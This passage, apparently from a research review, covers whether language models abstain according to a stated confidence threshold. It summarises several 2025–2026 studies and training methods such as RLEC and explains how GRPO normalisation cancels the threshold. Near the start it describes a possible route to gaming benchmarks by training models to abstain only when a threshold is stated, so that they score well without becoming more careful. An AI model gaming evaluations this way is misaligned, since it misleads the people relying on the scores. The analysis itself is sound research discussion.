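The last step is the hardest to defend because someone has to state the threshold. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang concede that users rarely do this in real prompts. For example, the office worker with a parcel to post does not type that her error penalty for customs forms is 3.7, although that follows from her figures.

An operator could state the threshold for her by writing it once into the system prompt, which the preprint's wording already allows. This would suit an assistant with a narrow job, such as checking stock for a chain of garages, where most mistakes do about the same harm. It would suit a general assistant less well, since the same threshold would again apply to both the quiz player and the plaque buyer.

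A model that does well on the proposed tests could still fail to apply the threshold in a deployed assistant. The tests state the threshold with every question. In a deployed assistant, it might be one line in several pages of instructions, followed by a long conversation that includes requests for drafts and summaries, where replies are neither simply right nor simply wrong.

Developers might also train models to abstain only when the prompt states a threshold. Such a model would score well on every test that states one but keep guessing on other prompts, which would be most of them if users rarely state thresholds. Kalai and colleagues hope that changing the scoring will steer the field towards more trustworthy systems, but a model could improve its score this way without becoming more careful elsewhere. A benchmark could guard against this by including some questions with no stated threshold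 and reporting those results separately. That would reopen the argument over which penalty to use for those questions, but it would at least show how the model behaves for most users.

Vempala comes closest to describing a control in his talk, when he says that the target "could change depending on the context". He and colleagues explicitly let the user name the target. A benchmark that specifies a 3-point penalty actually deducts the points. An operator can put almost the same sentence in a system prompt, but nobody will be keeping score, and often nobody will find out that the answer was wrong. The model then has to treat the penalty as an instruction about how careful to be, and training it to maximise points on a test may or may not teach it to do that.

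## Whether models follow a stated threshold without special training

An operator who writes a threshold into a system prompt usually has to rely on whatever the model learned in ordinary training. Whether that is enough depends partly on what counts as following a threshold. There are three possible tests, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. The model is responsive if it abstains more often when the threshold is higher.
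2. It is consistent if it answers whenever its reported confidence is above the threshold and abstains whenever it is below.
3. It is reliable if the share of its answers that are right is at least as high as the threshold.

In the ten-question example, a model that answers all ten questions at a threshold of 50 per cent and nine at 75 per cent is responsive, although it should answer only four at 75 per cent. A consistent model would answer only those four, but if it were overconfident, it might get fewer than three-quarters of them right and so not be reliable. Reliability is a demanding test only when the questions are hard, because a model that gets 95 per cent of a question set right can answer every question and still pass at a threshold of 75 per cent.

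Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested released models in this way, without training them further. They disagree even about whether models are responsive.

### Whether abstention rises with the threshold

The most encouraging evidence is the experiment in *Nature*. In February 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They set thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 per cent by offering credit for abstaining, so that at 75 per cent "I don't know" earned three-quarters of the credit for a right answer. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

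It is unclear which OpenAI model the study tested. The article lists GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the study's code, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost, $2,778.56, so they seem to describe the same run.

Kalai and colleagues also ran two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions, first with the question alone and then with the scoring rule for a threshold of 0, which tells the model to make its best guess. GPT-5-mini changed its behaviour almost completely:

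| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more of every 100 questions but got only about 6 more right. It had mostly been withholding answers that would have been wrong, so it had some idea of which questions it could not answer. But an instruction to always guess is much easier to follow than a threshold of 75 per cent, because the model does not need to judge its confidence.

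In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study released in March 2026, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at finer steps, with thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent in increments of 10. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. The prompt told the model to pick an answer, silently rate the probability that it was right, and output the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. Otherwise the model was to output 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose.

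The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent, and on only 34.4 per cent at higher thresholds. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent. With one, it abstained on every question at that threshold, and the researchers used that paraphrase for their main experiment.

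A human reader would hardly notice the difference between the prompt that failed and the one Kumaran and colleagues chose. Both ask for a silent rating from 0 to 100, and both offer the number 5 as the way to get help. Because the researchers picked the wording that produced the most abstention, their results for Gemma show what the model can do with a favourable prompt. An operator who wrote one sentence and never tested it could easily get the failed prompt's result. The researchers also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions when given the option, so their analysis covers only models that abstained more often than that.

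In January 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that models hardly changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty for errors grew. Their test, RiskEval, gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring rules with error penalties from 0.1 to 100. The test used all of GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and a fixed 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level problems) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The models kept answering almost everything, even at a penalty of 100, which implies a threshold of 99 per cent.

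The 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that models responded only weakly to the threshold. They gave four-option exam questions to six models released in 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with four combinations of points. The table gives the threshold that each combination implies and the six models' average score on GPQA. A model would score 1 if it answered every question correctly and 0 if it always abstained.

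| Right answer | Wrong answer | Implied threshold | Score, points not stated | Score, points stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 88.9% | −3.66 | −3.47 |
| +1 | −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 |
| +4 | −1 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| +8 | −1 | 11.1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, telling the models about the points helped only slightly, and they would have scored far higher by never answering. In the last two rows, even random guessing scores better on average than abstaining, but the models still abstained on some questions, which slightly lowered their scores.

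Wu and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best choice was to abstain on every question, however confident the model was. On GPQA, the models abstained on only 6 to 42 per cent of questions.

### Whether decisions match the model's confidence

In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence and checked each decision against it. At penalties of 10 or more, which imply thresholds of at least 91 per cent, the models' decisions on Humanity's Last Exam often contradicted their stated confidence. The share that agreed ranged from 12 per cent for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 62 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

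A model can get a higher consistency figure here just by being more overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an average confidence of 85 per cent, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 73 percentage points. It often claimed to be nearly certain, so answering was often consistent with its stated confidence. DeepSeek's gap was smaller, at 47 points, and its lower confidence would have required it to abstain more often.

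Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple rule had made the decision for it, releasing an answer only when the stated confidence was above the threshold. They divided scores by one plus the penalty so that they could average over different penalties. At penalties of 10 or more, a wrong answer then loses between 0.91 and 0.99, while a right one earns at most 0.09. These are the results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam:

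| Model | Model decides | Rule decides | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.685 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.450 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | 0.313 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores, so two of them differ slightly from the difference between the columns.)

The rule would have raised all ten models' scores, by between 0.31 and 0.69. But all ten would still have scored below zero, so answering nothing would have been better. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its average confidence was only 51 per cent and the rule therefore withheld most of its answers. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were better calibrated, the rule lifted three of the ten above zero, including GPT-5-mini, which went from −0.181 to 0.007.

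The rule could also lower scores. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on school arithmetic, with an average confidence of 81 per cent and an accuracy of about 97 per cent. The rule therefore withheld correct answers and cut the model's score from 0.005 to 0.002.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not govern its decisions. If so, a model could look inconsistent while following some other internal estimate. In the DeepMind study, Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence differently. They first asked each question with no option to abstain and recorded the probability the model gave its chosen answer. They corrected these probabilities using 1,000 separate questions, then checked whether the corrected values predicted the model's later decisions.

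Models followed a stated threshold without special training. In a statistical analysis of 11,000 decisions by GPT-4o, the model's earlier confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence on whether it abstained. Question difficulty had almost no additional influence once the analysis included confidence. In all four models analysed, confidence stated in words also helped to predict abstention, even though it was worse than the measured probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

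Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence caused the decisions by altering it directly in Gemma. They compared the model's internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions at the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent at the strongest shift towards high confidence. The prompt gave no numerical threshold, but the result is good evidence that a confidence signal inside the model helps determine whether it abstains.

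A model can use its confidence and still apply the threshold badly. The equation that the researchers fitted to GPT-4o's decisions gives the threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A consistent model with a confidence of 80 per cent would answer at any threshold below 80 per cent. With the same confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46 per cent. By the same equation, at a threshold of 75 per cent it needed a confidence of about 96 per cent to answer half the time. Even at a threshold of 0, when it should always have answered, it needed about 54 per cent.

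GPT-4o's decisions also changed gradually. From the point where it was equally likely to answer or abstain, the threshold had to rise by about 31 percentage points before the chance of abstaining reached 73 per cent. A small change in the setting, such as from 75 to 80 per cent, would therefore have had little effect on whether it answered any one question.

GPT-4o treated one extra point of confidence as offsetting 1.80 points of threshold, when the correct ratio is 1. The ratio was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma. An operator who moves the same system prompt from one model to another may therefore get a very different balance between answering and abstaining, even if both models know the same facts.

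### Whether enough of the answers are right

Kalai and colleagues report that all four of their main models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so fewer than 75 per cent of the models' answers were right at a threshold of 75 per cent, and fewer than 90 per cent at a threshold of 90 per cent. The models had become more cautious, but not cautious enough, and would have scored higher by refusing every question.

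At a penalty of 1, which implies a threshold of 50 per cent, all four scored above zero. The scores below are the share of questions answered rightly minus the share answered wrongly:

| Model | Question only | Scoring rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule improved every score, most of all for Grok 4. But all four models would have met a 50 per cent threshold without being told about it, so meeting it is weak evidence that they can reliably meet a stated threshold.

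The article's main purpose was to test whether stating the scoring rule rewards developers for reducing hallucinations, and the researchers describe the experiment as stylised. They used each model's default settings and did not tune the prompts. They did test one simple aid, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This improved all four models' scores at every penalty above zero, so the models had evidently been making some avoidable mistakes when deciding on their own whether to answer. At a penalty of 1, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

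In the DeepMind study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy responded only weakly to the threshold. For every 10 points added to the threshold, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about 1.1 percentage points. When it could not abstain, it got 63.7 per cent of the questions right. If its accuracy started near that level and rose at a constant rate, then at a threshold of 90 per cent only about 74 per cent of its answers would have been right.

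This happened even though the model abstained more than its instructions required, because it often abstained on the wrong questions. In an earlier round, the prompt gave GPT-4o no numerical threshold and only advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o then abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have left accuracy at about 64 per cent, while choosing perfectly which ones to skip would have raised it to 100.

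The changes to Gemma's internal confidence had a similar effect. Coverage fell from 93 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence to 33.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence, but accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 53.7 to 59.2 per cent. If an assistant behaved like this, the plaque buyer could raise her threshold, lose most of her answers and still be unable to trust the rest.

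On GSM8K, the arithmetic problems in RiskEval, by contrast, nine of the ten models had positive average scores at penalties of 10 or more, even though they had hardly changed their behaviour in response to the penalty. They scored well because they were nearly always right. An operator who tested a threshold on easy questions might therefore mistakenly conclude that the model was obeying it.

### Why the studies disagree

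The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause:

| Models | What the prompt stated | Questions | How to abstain | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5 | Credit for abstaining, equal to the threshold | Obscure facts, open answers | Give no answer | Rose in all cases but one |
| GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B | The threshold and how to apply it | Obscure facts, four options | Choose "5" to ask for advice | Rose for GPT-4o; depended on wording for Gemma |
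| Ten models in RiskEval | Penalty only | Expert problems, science, arithmetic | Write "ABSTAIN" | Almost none |
| Six models from 2024 | Points only | Medicine, general knowledge, science; four options | Choose "N" to refuse | Too little, even when abstaining was always best |

Differences between the models cannot be the whole explanation, because two models behaved differently in different studies. GPT-5-mini withheld 63.2 per cent of its answers on SimpleQA without being instructed to, yet it was one of the ten models that kept answering in RiskEval. GPT-4o was too cautious in the DeepMind study, but in another study, on GPQA with a penalty of 8, telling it the points raised its score only from −3.34 to −3.21. Both studies used four-option questions, so the answer format does not explain the difference in GPT-4o's behaviour either.

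Larger models did not consistently gain more than smaller ones from being told the points. Wu and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies. With a penalty of 8, the larger model gained more in all three pairs on GPQA, but the smaller one gained more in two of the three pairs on medical exam questions.

Overconfidence explains many of the wrong answers, but not why abstention in RiskEval stayed flat as the penalty rose. Wang and colleagues found that the models reported much the same confidence at every penalty. If the models had used that confidence to decide when to answer, they would have abstained more often at higher penalties.

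The models could work out what a penalty implies when they did not also have a question to answer. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the exam question with a pure gamble, worded in 100 different ways, in which the model could pick one of four boxes or decline, under the same scoring. In the extreme case where declining is always best, the models declined 93 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 42 per cent when given exam questions.

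The researchers concluded that the models struggle to combine three tasks: answering the question, estimating confidence and weighing the points. They therefore gave the model each task in a separate call and passed the results to the next call. On GPQA, with a penalty of 8, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's from −3.21 to −0.05. The models also calculated expected scores far more often. Listing the three steps in a single prompt hardly helped; the average score was −3.43.

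Two reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, had the same weakness. With the same penalty, separate calls raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. This explanation has more direct experimental support than any of the others. But separate calls lower the score when the threshold is very low, because the models still sometimes abstain when they should always guess. With 4 points for a right answer and 1 lost for a wrong one, the average score fell from 0.34 to 0.30.

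But that explanation does not fit the DeepMind result, where GPT-4o responded to the threshold even though it had to do everything in a single call, with at most three tokens (words or parts of words) of output. One important difference is that the prompt stated the threshold, so GPT-4o only had to compare two percentages. A model told only about a penalty has to convert it into a threshold first. The models in the *Nature* tests didn't need this step either, because the credit for abstaining, 75 per cent, is the same number as the threshold.

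This could plausibly explain much of the disagreement, but the evidence is indirect. In a small side experiment, Kalai and colleagues replaced the credit for abstaining with a penalty and report that performance seemed similar. That counts against the explanation, at least for recent large models. None of the four studies tested one model on the same questions across the full range of values, with the threshold stated in one prompt and only a penalty in another.

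The kind of question might matter too. A model asked for an obscure date may have some internal signal that it does not remember it. After working through a physics problem, though, a model has an argument for its answer, which could make it less likely to abstain even if the argument contains a mistake. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain the flat abstention in RiskEval, which appeared on school arithmetic as well as on expert problems. But RiskEval included no set of obscure facts like SimpleQA, so it does not show whether the same prompt would work better on those.

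Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. To check whether their prompt was unclear, they added an instruction to use confidence when deciding and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference. However, both versions of the prompt also told the model to "Provide your best answer". On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining when told to make its best guess. The similar phrase in RiskEval might have outweighed the penalty, but the researchers did not try removing it.

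The studies also differed in what counted as abstaining. To abstain, GPT-4o could ask an all-knowing model for advice in the DeepMind study, but had to refuse in the study by Wu and colleagues. A model trained to be helpful might be more likely to ask for advice than to refuse, because asking sounds helpful, but neither study tested this by changing only that part of the prompt.

The newest models in the four studies date from December 2025, so the results don't cover any model released in the second half of 2026. An operator can still test a newer model by asking it a few hundred questions with known answers at several thresholds. The questions should resemble those her users ask, and some should be hard enough for the model to get wrong. She should also try more than one wording, since a prompt that fails on one model may work when paraphrased. If the model abstains more but still gives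 too many wrong answers, she can set a stricter threshold than the one she wants and test again. With a model like GPT-4o, though, even a much stricter threshold might raise accuracy by only a few points.

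## Training one model to follow any stated threshold

Ordinary training does little to make a model follow a stated threshold, so several groups have tried changing it. In reinforcement learning, a model answers practice questions, a program scores each reply, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the program uses the exam scheme with a fixed error penalty, a model that maximises its score will apply the threshold implied by the penalty the developer chose.

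### A separate model for each penalty

TruthRL, the training method with a fixed penalty of 1, builds in a threshold of 50 per cent. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using factual questions with retrieved documents. Training cut wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent of questions and raised correct answers from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. When they scored abstentions as mistakes instead, the model answered 60.3 per cent of questions correctly and 39.5 per cent wrongly, because it almost never abstained.

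That suits someone whose threshold happens to be 50 per cent. To cover other needs, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They started each time from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and used the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows how the models did on problems held back from training:

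| Penalty in training | Implied threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Every model's accuracy on the questions it answered is above its threshold. But a model that answered almost everything would also have met every threshold up to 83 per cent, so only the last row really tests whether a model follows its threshold.

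Mohamadi and colleagues then scored every model under every penalty. At a penalty of 10, the model trained without a penalty scored −0.20 per question and the one trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.39, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. But models trained with neighbouring penalties were nearly interchangeable. The two trained with penalties of 1 and 10 would have been enough, since at every penalty tested one of them scored within about 0.01 points of the best model.

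Training with large penalties can make a model abstain too often. In a second experiment, a smaller model was trained on puzzles about an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97 per cent early in training before falling back to about 10 per cent. With a penalty of 20, which implies a threshold of 95 per cent, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle.

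Heavy penalties also made models give up on puzzles they could have solved. On one puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right every time, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 72 per cent of the time. The stated reason was time or effort in 59 per cent of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and the puzzle's difficulty in only 23 per cent. The penalty apparently changed how long the models kept trying, as well as how sure they had to be to answer.

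An operator who had all five MATH models could ask the strictest one first and pass each question it declined to the next strictest. Together, the five models answered 90.0 per cent of questions correctly and 10.0 per cent incorrectly, using an average of 1.6 models per question. The first four, which leave out the model trained without a penalty, answered 88.5 per cent correctly and 6.9 per cent incorrectly. The operator could therefore set the level of caution by choosing where to stop, but would have to keep several models running, and a user would still be limited to the few settings those models offered.

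### Early attempts with a single model

A single model that reads the penalty from the prompt would avoid both problems. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by picking a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each practice problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

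They suggest that the model partly treated the changing penalty as noise. If a model ignores the penalty stated in the prompt, training it with random penalties is the same as training it with their average, which here is 3.6 and implies a threshold of 78 per cent. A model they trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained to adjust to the stated penalty.

In their revised text, Mohamadi et al. say only that training one model to serve every risk preference remains an "open optimization problem", though He et al. cite them as arguing that one model lacks the capacity to do so. Mohamadi et al. do show that separate models specialised for different penalties can perform better. They compared these with a single model trained to state its confidence, applying the threshold that matched each penalty as a cutoff. At a penalty of 10, the specialist answered 62.9 per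 cent of the problems correctly and the confidence-stating model only 42.7 per cent, with almost the same share of wrong answers. At a penalty of 1, the two were nearly level.

A team led by ByteDance made a similar attempt in December 2025. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) called their method Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each practice question, they drew a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt using the sentence Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and scored the reply with the matching penalty.

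The stated threshold barely changed how often the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, abstained or answered wrongly on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. As training went on, it gave fewer wrong answers at every threshold, but it abstained even at a threshold of 0, when it should always have answered. Wu, Liu and colleagues blamed the random thresholds, which they thought made training too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

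They therefore took the threshold out of the prompt and trained models to give a confidence score, which an external rule could compare with any threshold. In one version, the model states its confidence after its answer. In the other, the score comes from the critic, a second network used during training to predict whether the answer will be right.

Both versions worked well on mathematics, the subject they were trained on. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one about 90 per cent of the time with stated confidence and 88 per cent with the critic. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for its confidence, the figure was 71 per cent. The trained models also solved at least as many problems as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

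The researchers also tested whether the skill carried over to SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, and the results were much worse. The model with stated confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones 70 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent before training. The researchers describe its calibration as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but both were poorly calibrated. The small model got about 6 per cent of the questions right, and the published figures imply that with a cutoff of 50 per cent, at most about 11 per cent of the answers it released would have been right.

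Wu, Liu and colleagues also trained models to assign a separate confidence to each step of a written solution. Deleting a doubtful step would leave a gap in the argument, so they proposed highlighting it instead. Highlighting would also suit the list of drug interactions described earlier.

### How the training method erased the threshold

In an October 2026 preprint, He and colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, argue that Explicit Risk Thresholding failed because of a step in the training calculations. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), removes that step.

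Explicit Risk Thresholding used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, typically eight, and scores each reply. A reply's advantage is the difference between its score and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

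Suppose the model gives six right answers and two wrong ones. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a wrong answer scores −1. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it scores −9. The advantages are:

| Threshold | Average score | Spread | Right and wrong, after dividing | Right and wrong, without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.58 and −1.73 | 0.5 and −1.5 |
| 90% | −1.5 | 4.33 | 0.58 and −1.73 | 2.5 and −7.5 |

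After the division, the two thresholds give identical advantages. The penalty for a mistake is nine times as large at 90 per cent, but the spread grows with the penalty, so dividing by the spread cancels the difference. This happens whenever a group contains only two different scores. If *ρ* is the share of replies with the higher score, the advantages are √((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*) and −√(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)), and neither formula includes the threshold.

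Suppose one group has four abstentions and four wrong answers, and another has four abstentions and four right answers. After the division, an abstention gets an advantage of 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, whatever the stated threshold. If such groups are equally common, these advantages cancel out, so the model is in effect trained towards a threshold of 50 per cent.

Without the division, an abstention at a threshold of 90 per cent gets 4.5 in the group with wrong answers and −0.5 in the group with right ones. Nine groups with right answers now offset one with wrong answers, which is the ratio that threshold requires.

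The model can still learn about the threshold from a group with all three outcomes, even after the division. If it gives five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average score is 0.375 at a threshold of 50 per cent and −1.625 at 90 per cent. The abstention scores 0, which is below average at 50 per cent, so training discourages it, and above average at 90 per cent, so training encourages it. But He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer as training went on. Most groups eventually had a single outcome, such as eight right answers, and the model learns nothing from these because every advantage is zero. Doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem.

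The researchers tested the explanation directly. When they reproduced Explicit Risk Thresholding, the model's abstention rates at thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 per cent were almost the same throughout training. RLEC, which does not divide by the spread, produced clearly different rates. When they restored the division in RLEC and changed nothing else, the rates converged. This is good evidence that, in their set-up, the division was enough to stop the threshold from affecting how often the model abstained.

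But the division cannot explain every failure. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that leaves it out, and their single model still responded only weakly to the penalty, possibly because they trained for at most 150 steps, while RLEC's training ran for nearly 600. The separate models trained on the same problems for the same time differed widely, so the problems were hard enough to show an effect.

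### Keeping large penalties under control

Without the division, the advantages grow with the penalty, which rises without limit as the threshold approaches 100 per cent. In the group of six right and two wrong answers, the advantages are five times as large at a threshold of 90 per cent as at 50. The same model has to learn every threshold, so questions with strict thresholds can outweigh the others and make training unstable.

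He and colleagues therefore multiply all the scores for a question by (1 − *t*)ᵇ, where *b* is a number that they choose. The factor gets smaller as the threshold rises, which shrinks the largest penalties. As with the earlier scheme that multiplied the scores by 1 − *t*, the best decision stays the same. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, answering now earns on average:

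(1 − *t*)ᵇ⁻¹ × (*q* − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is above *t*, as before. What does change is how strongly each threshold affects the training. For the same group of six right and two wrong answers, the advantages are:

| *b* | Right and wrong at 50% | Right and wrong at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2.5 and −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 and −1.06 | 0.79 and −2.37 |
| 1 | 0.25 and −0.75 | 0.25 and −0.75 |

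With *b* = 1, the threshold again makes no difference in groups without abstentions. A right answer scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, so the gap between them is always 1. The threshold still matters in groups that contain abstentions. At 90 per cent, for example, a wrong answer scores 0.9 below an abstention and a right answer 0.1 above it. Even so, a model trained with *b* = 1 throughout hardly distinguished the thresholds, perhaps because the signal to abstain was too weak. At 90 per cent, the penalty for a wrong answer was 0.9 points instead of 9.

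RLEC starts with *b* = 0 and raises it steadily to 1 by the end of training. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty for a wrong answer therefore falls from 9 to about 2.8 halfway through and 0.9 at the end. The model is meant to learn to tell the thresholds apart while the differences between their penalties are large, then stabilise as those differences shrink.

### How well RLEC works

He and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B, on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics problems. The other half were from a version of HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several supplied paragraphs, but with some of the necessary paragraphs missing. For most questions, the researchers drew a threshold between 0 and 90 per cent. In the prompt, they told the model to give a final answer only if it was at least that confident, and they did not mention points.

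They then tested the models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the stated threshold rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the smaller RLEC model's average abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, which was still 9 points below the 90 per cent threshold. Models trained with TruthRL, Explicit Risk Thresholding or ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed as the threshold rose.

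At a threshold of 0, it got 57.4 per cent of all the test questions right, almost as many as the model given ordinary reinforcement learning, which got 58.2 per cent.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The researchers measured the shortfall, meaning how far answered accuracy fell below the threshold, and averaged it over ten thresholds from 0 to 90 per cent. They also calculated a score in which a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and abstaining earns 0. These are the smaller model's results on five of the eight sets:

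| Questions | Right at threshold 0 | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, RLEC | Score, ordinary training | Score, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.2% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.480 | 0.477 |
| HotpotQA (supplied paragraphs) | 67.6% | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.237 | 0.264 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.2% | 0.175 | 0.157 | −0.090 | −0.016 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 19.8% | 0.258 | 0.090 | −0.162 | 0.056 |
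| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 4.8% | 0.389 | 0.381 | −0.213 | −0.107 |

The score improved most on AIME, where it rose from well below zero to above zero. On SimpleQA Verified, RLEC hardly reduced the shortfall, which was still 0.381, close to the worst possible result of 0.45 for a model that gets every answer wrong. The score improved because the model answered fewer of these questions, but nearly all the answers it gave were still wrong. The larger model did little better, with a shortfall of 0.368.

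This affects the two people who asked about the bridge, because the year it opened is this kind of fact. The training may be part of the cause. It taught the model to assess its calculations and identify missing paragraphs, but neither exercise required it to detect when it could not recall a date.

### Comparison with a model that states its confidence

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR. RLCR trains a model to report its confidence, and an external rule compares that confidence with the threshold. With all the test questions pooled, the smaller model had a much lower shortfall with RLEC than with RLCR (0.013 against 0.090), but also a lower score (0.214 against 0.235).

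The gap in shortfall seems to come from the scoring rules. If a model answered nothing at some threshold, the researchers counted its answered accuracy there as zero. At 90 per cent this adds exactly 0.090 to the average, which is RLCR's whole shortfall. The smaller RLCR model apparently never reported a confidence of 90 per cent or more. If answering nothing did not count as a shortfall, RLCR's would be close to zero and lower than RLEC's. But a model that gets 93 per cent of school arithmetic questions right and still refuses to answer them at a threshold of 90 per cent is not much use to anyone who sets that threshold.

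With the larger model, RLEC did better than RLCR, scoring 0.188 against 0.146 when the eight sets were weighted equally. Almost all of that advantage came from the two sets of obscure facts, where RLCR was more overconfident and gave more wrong answers. At the same coverage, the two methods had similar error rates. This suggests that RLEC scored higher because the stated threshold led it to a more suitable balance between coverage and errors, not because it had become noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

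It also allowed finer adjustments. The researchers tested thresholds one percentage point apart on two years of AIME problems, with 1,024 attempts at each problem for every threshold. Abstention rose steadily with the threshold, apart from small fluctuations, and accuracy on answered attempts generally met the threshold. At the low end, raising the threshold removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. RLCR's model gave confidence scores only in steps of 10 points, although its instructions allowed any number, so cutoffs of 72 and 78 per cent would have had the same effect.

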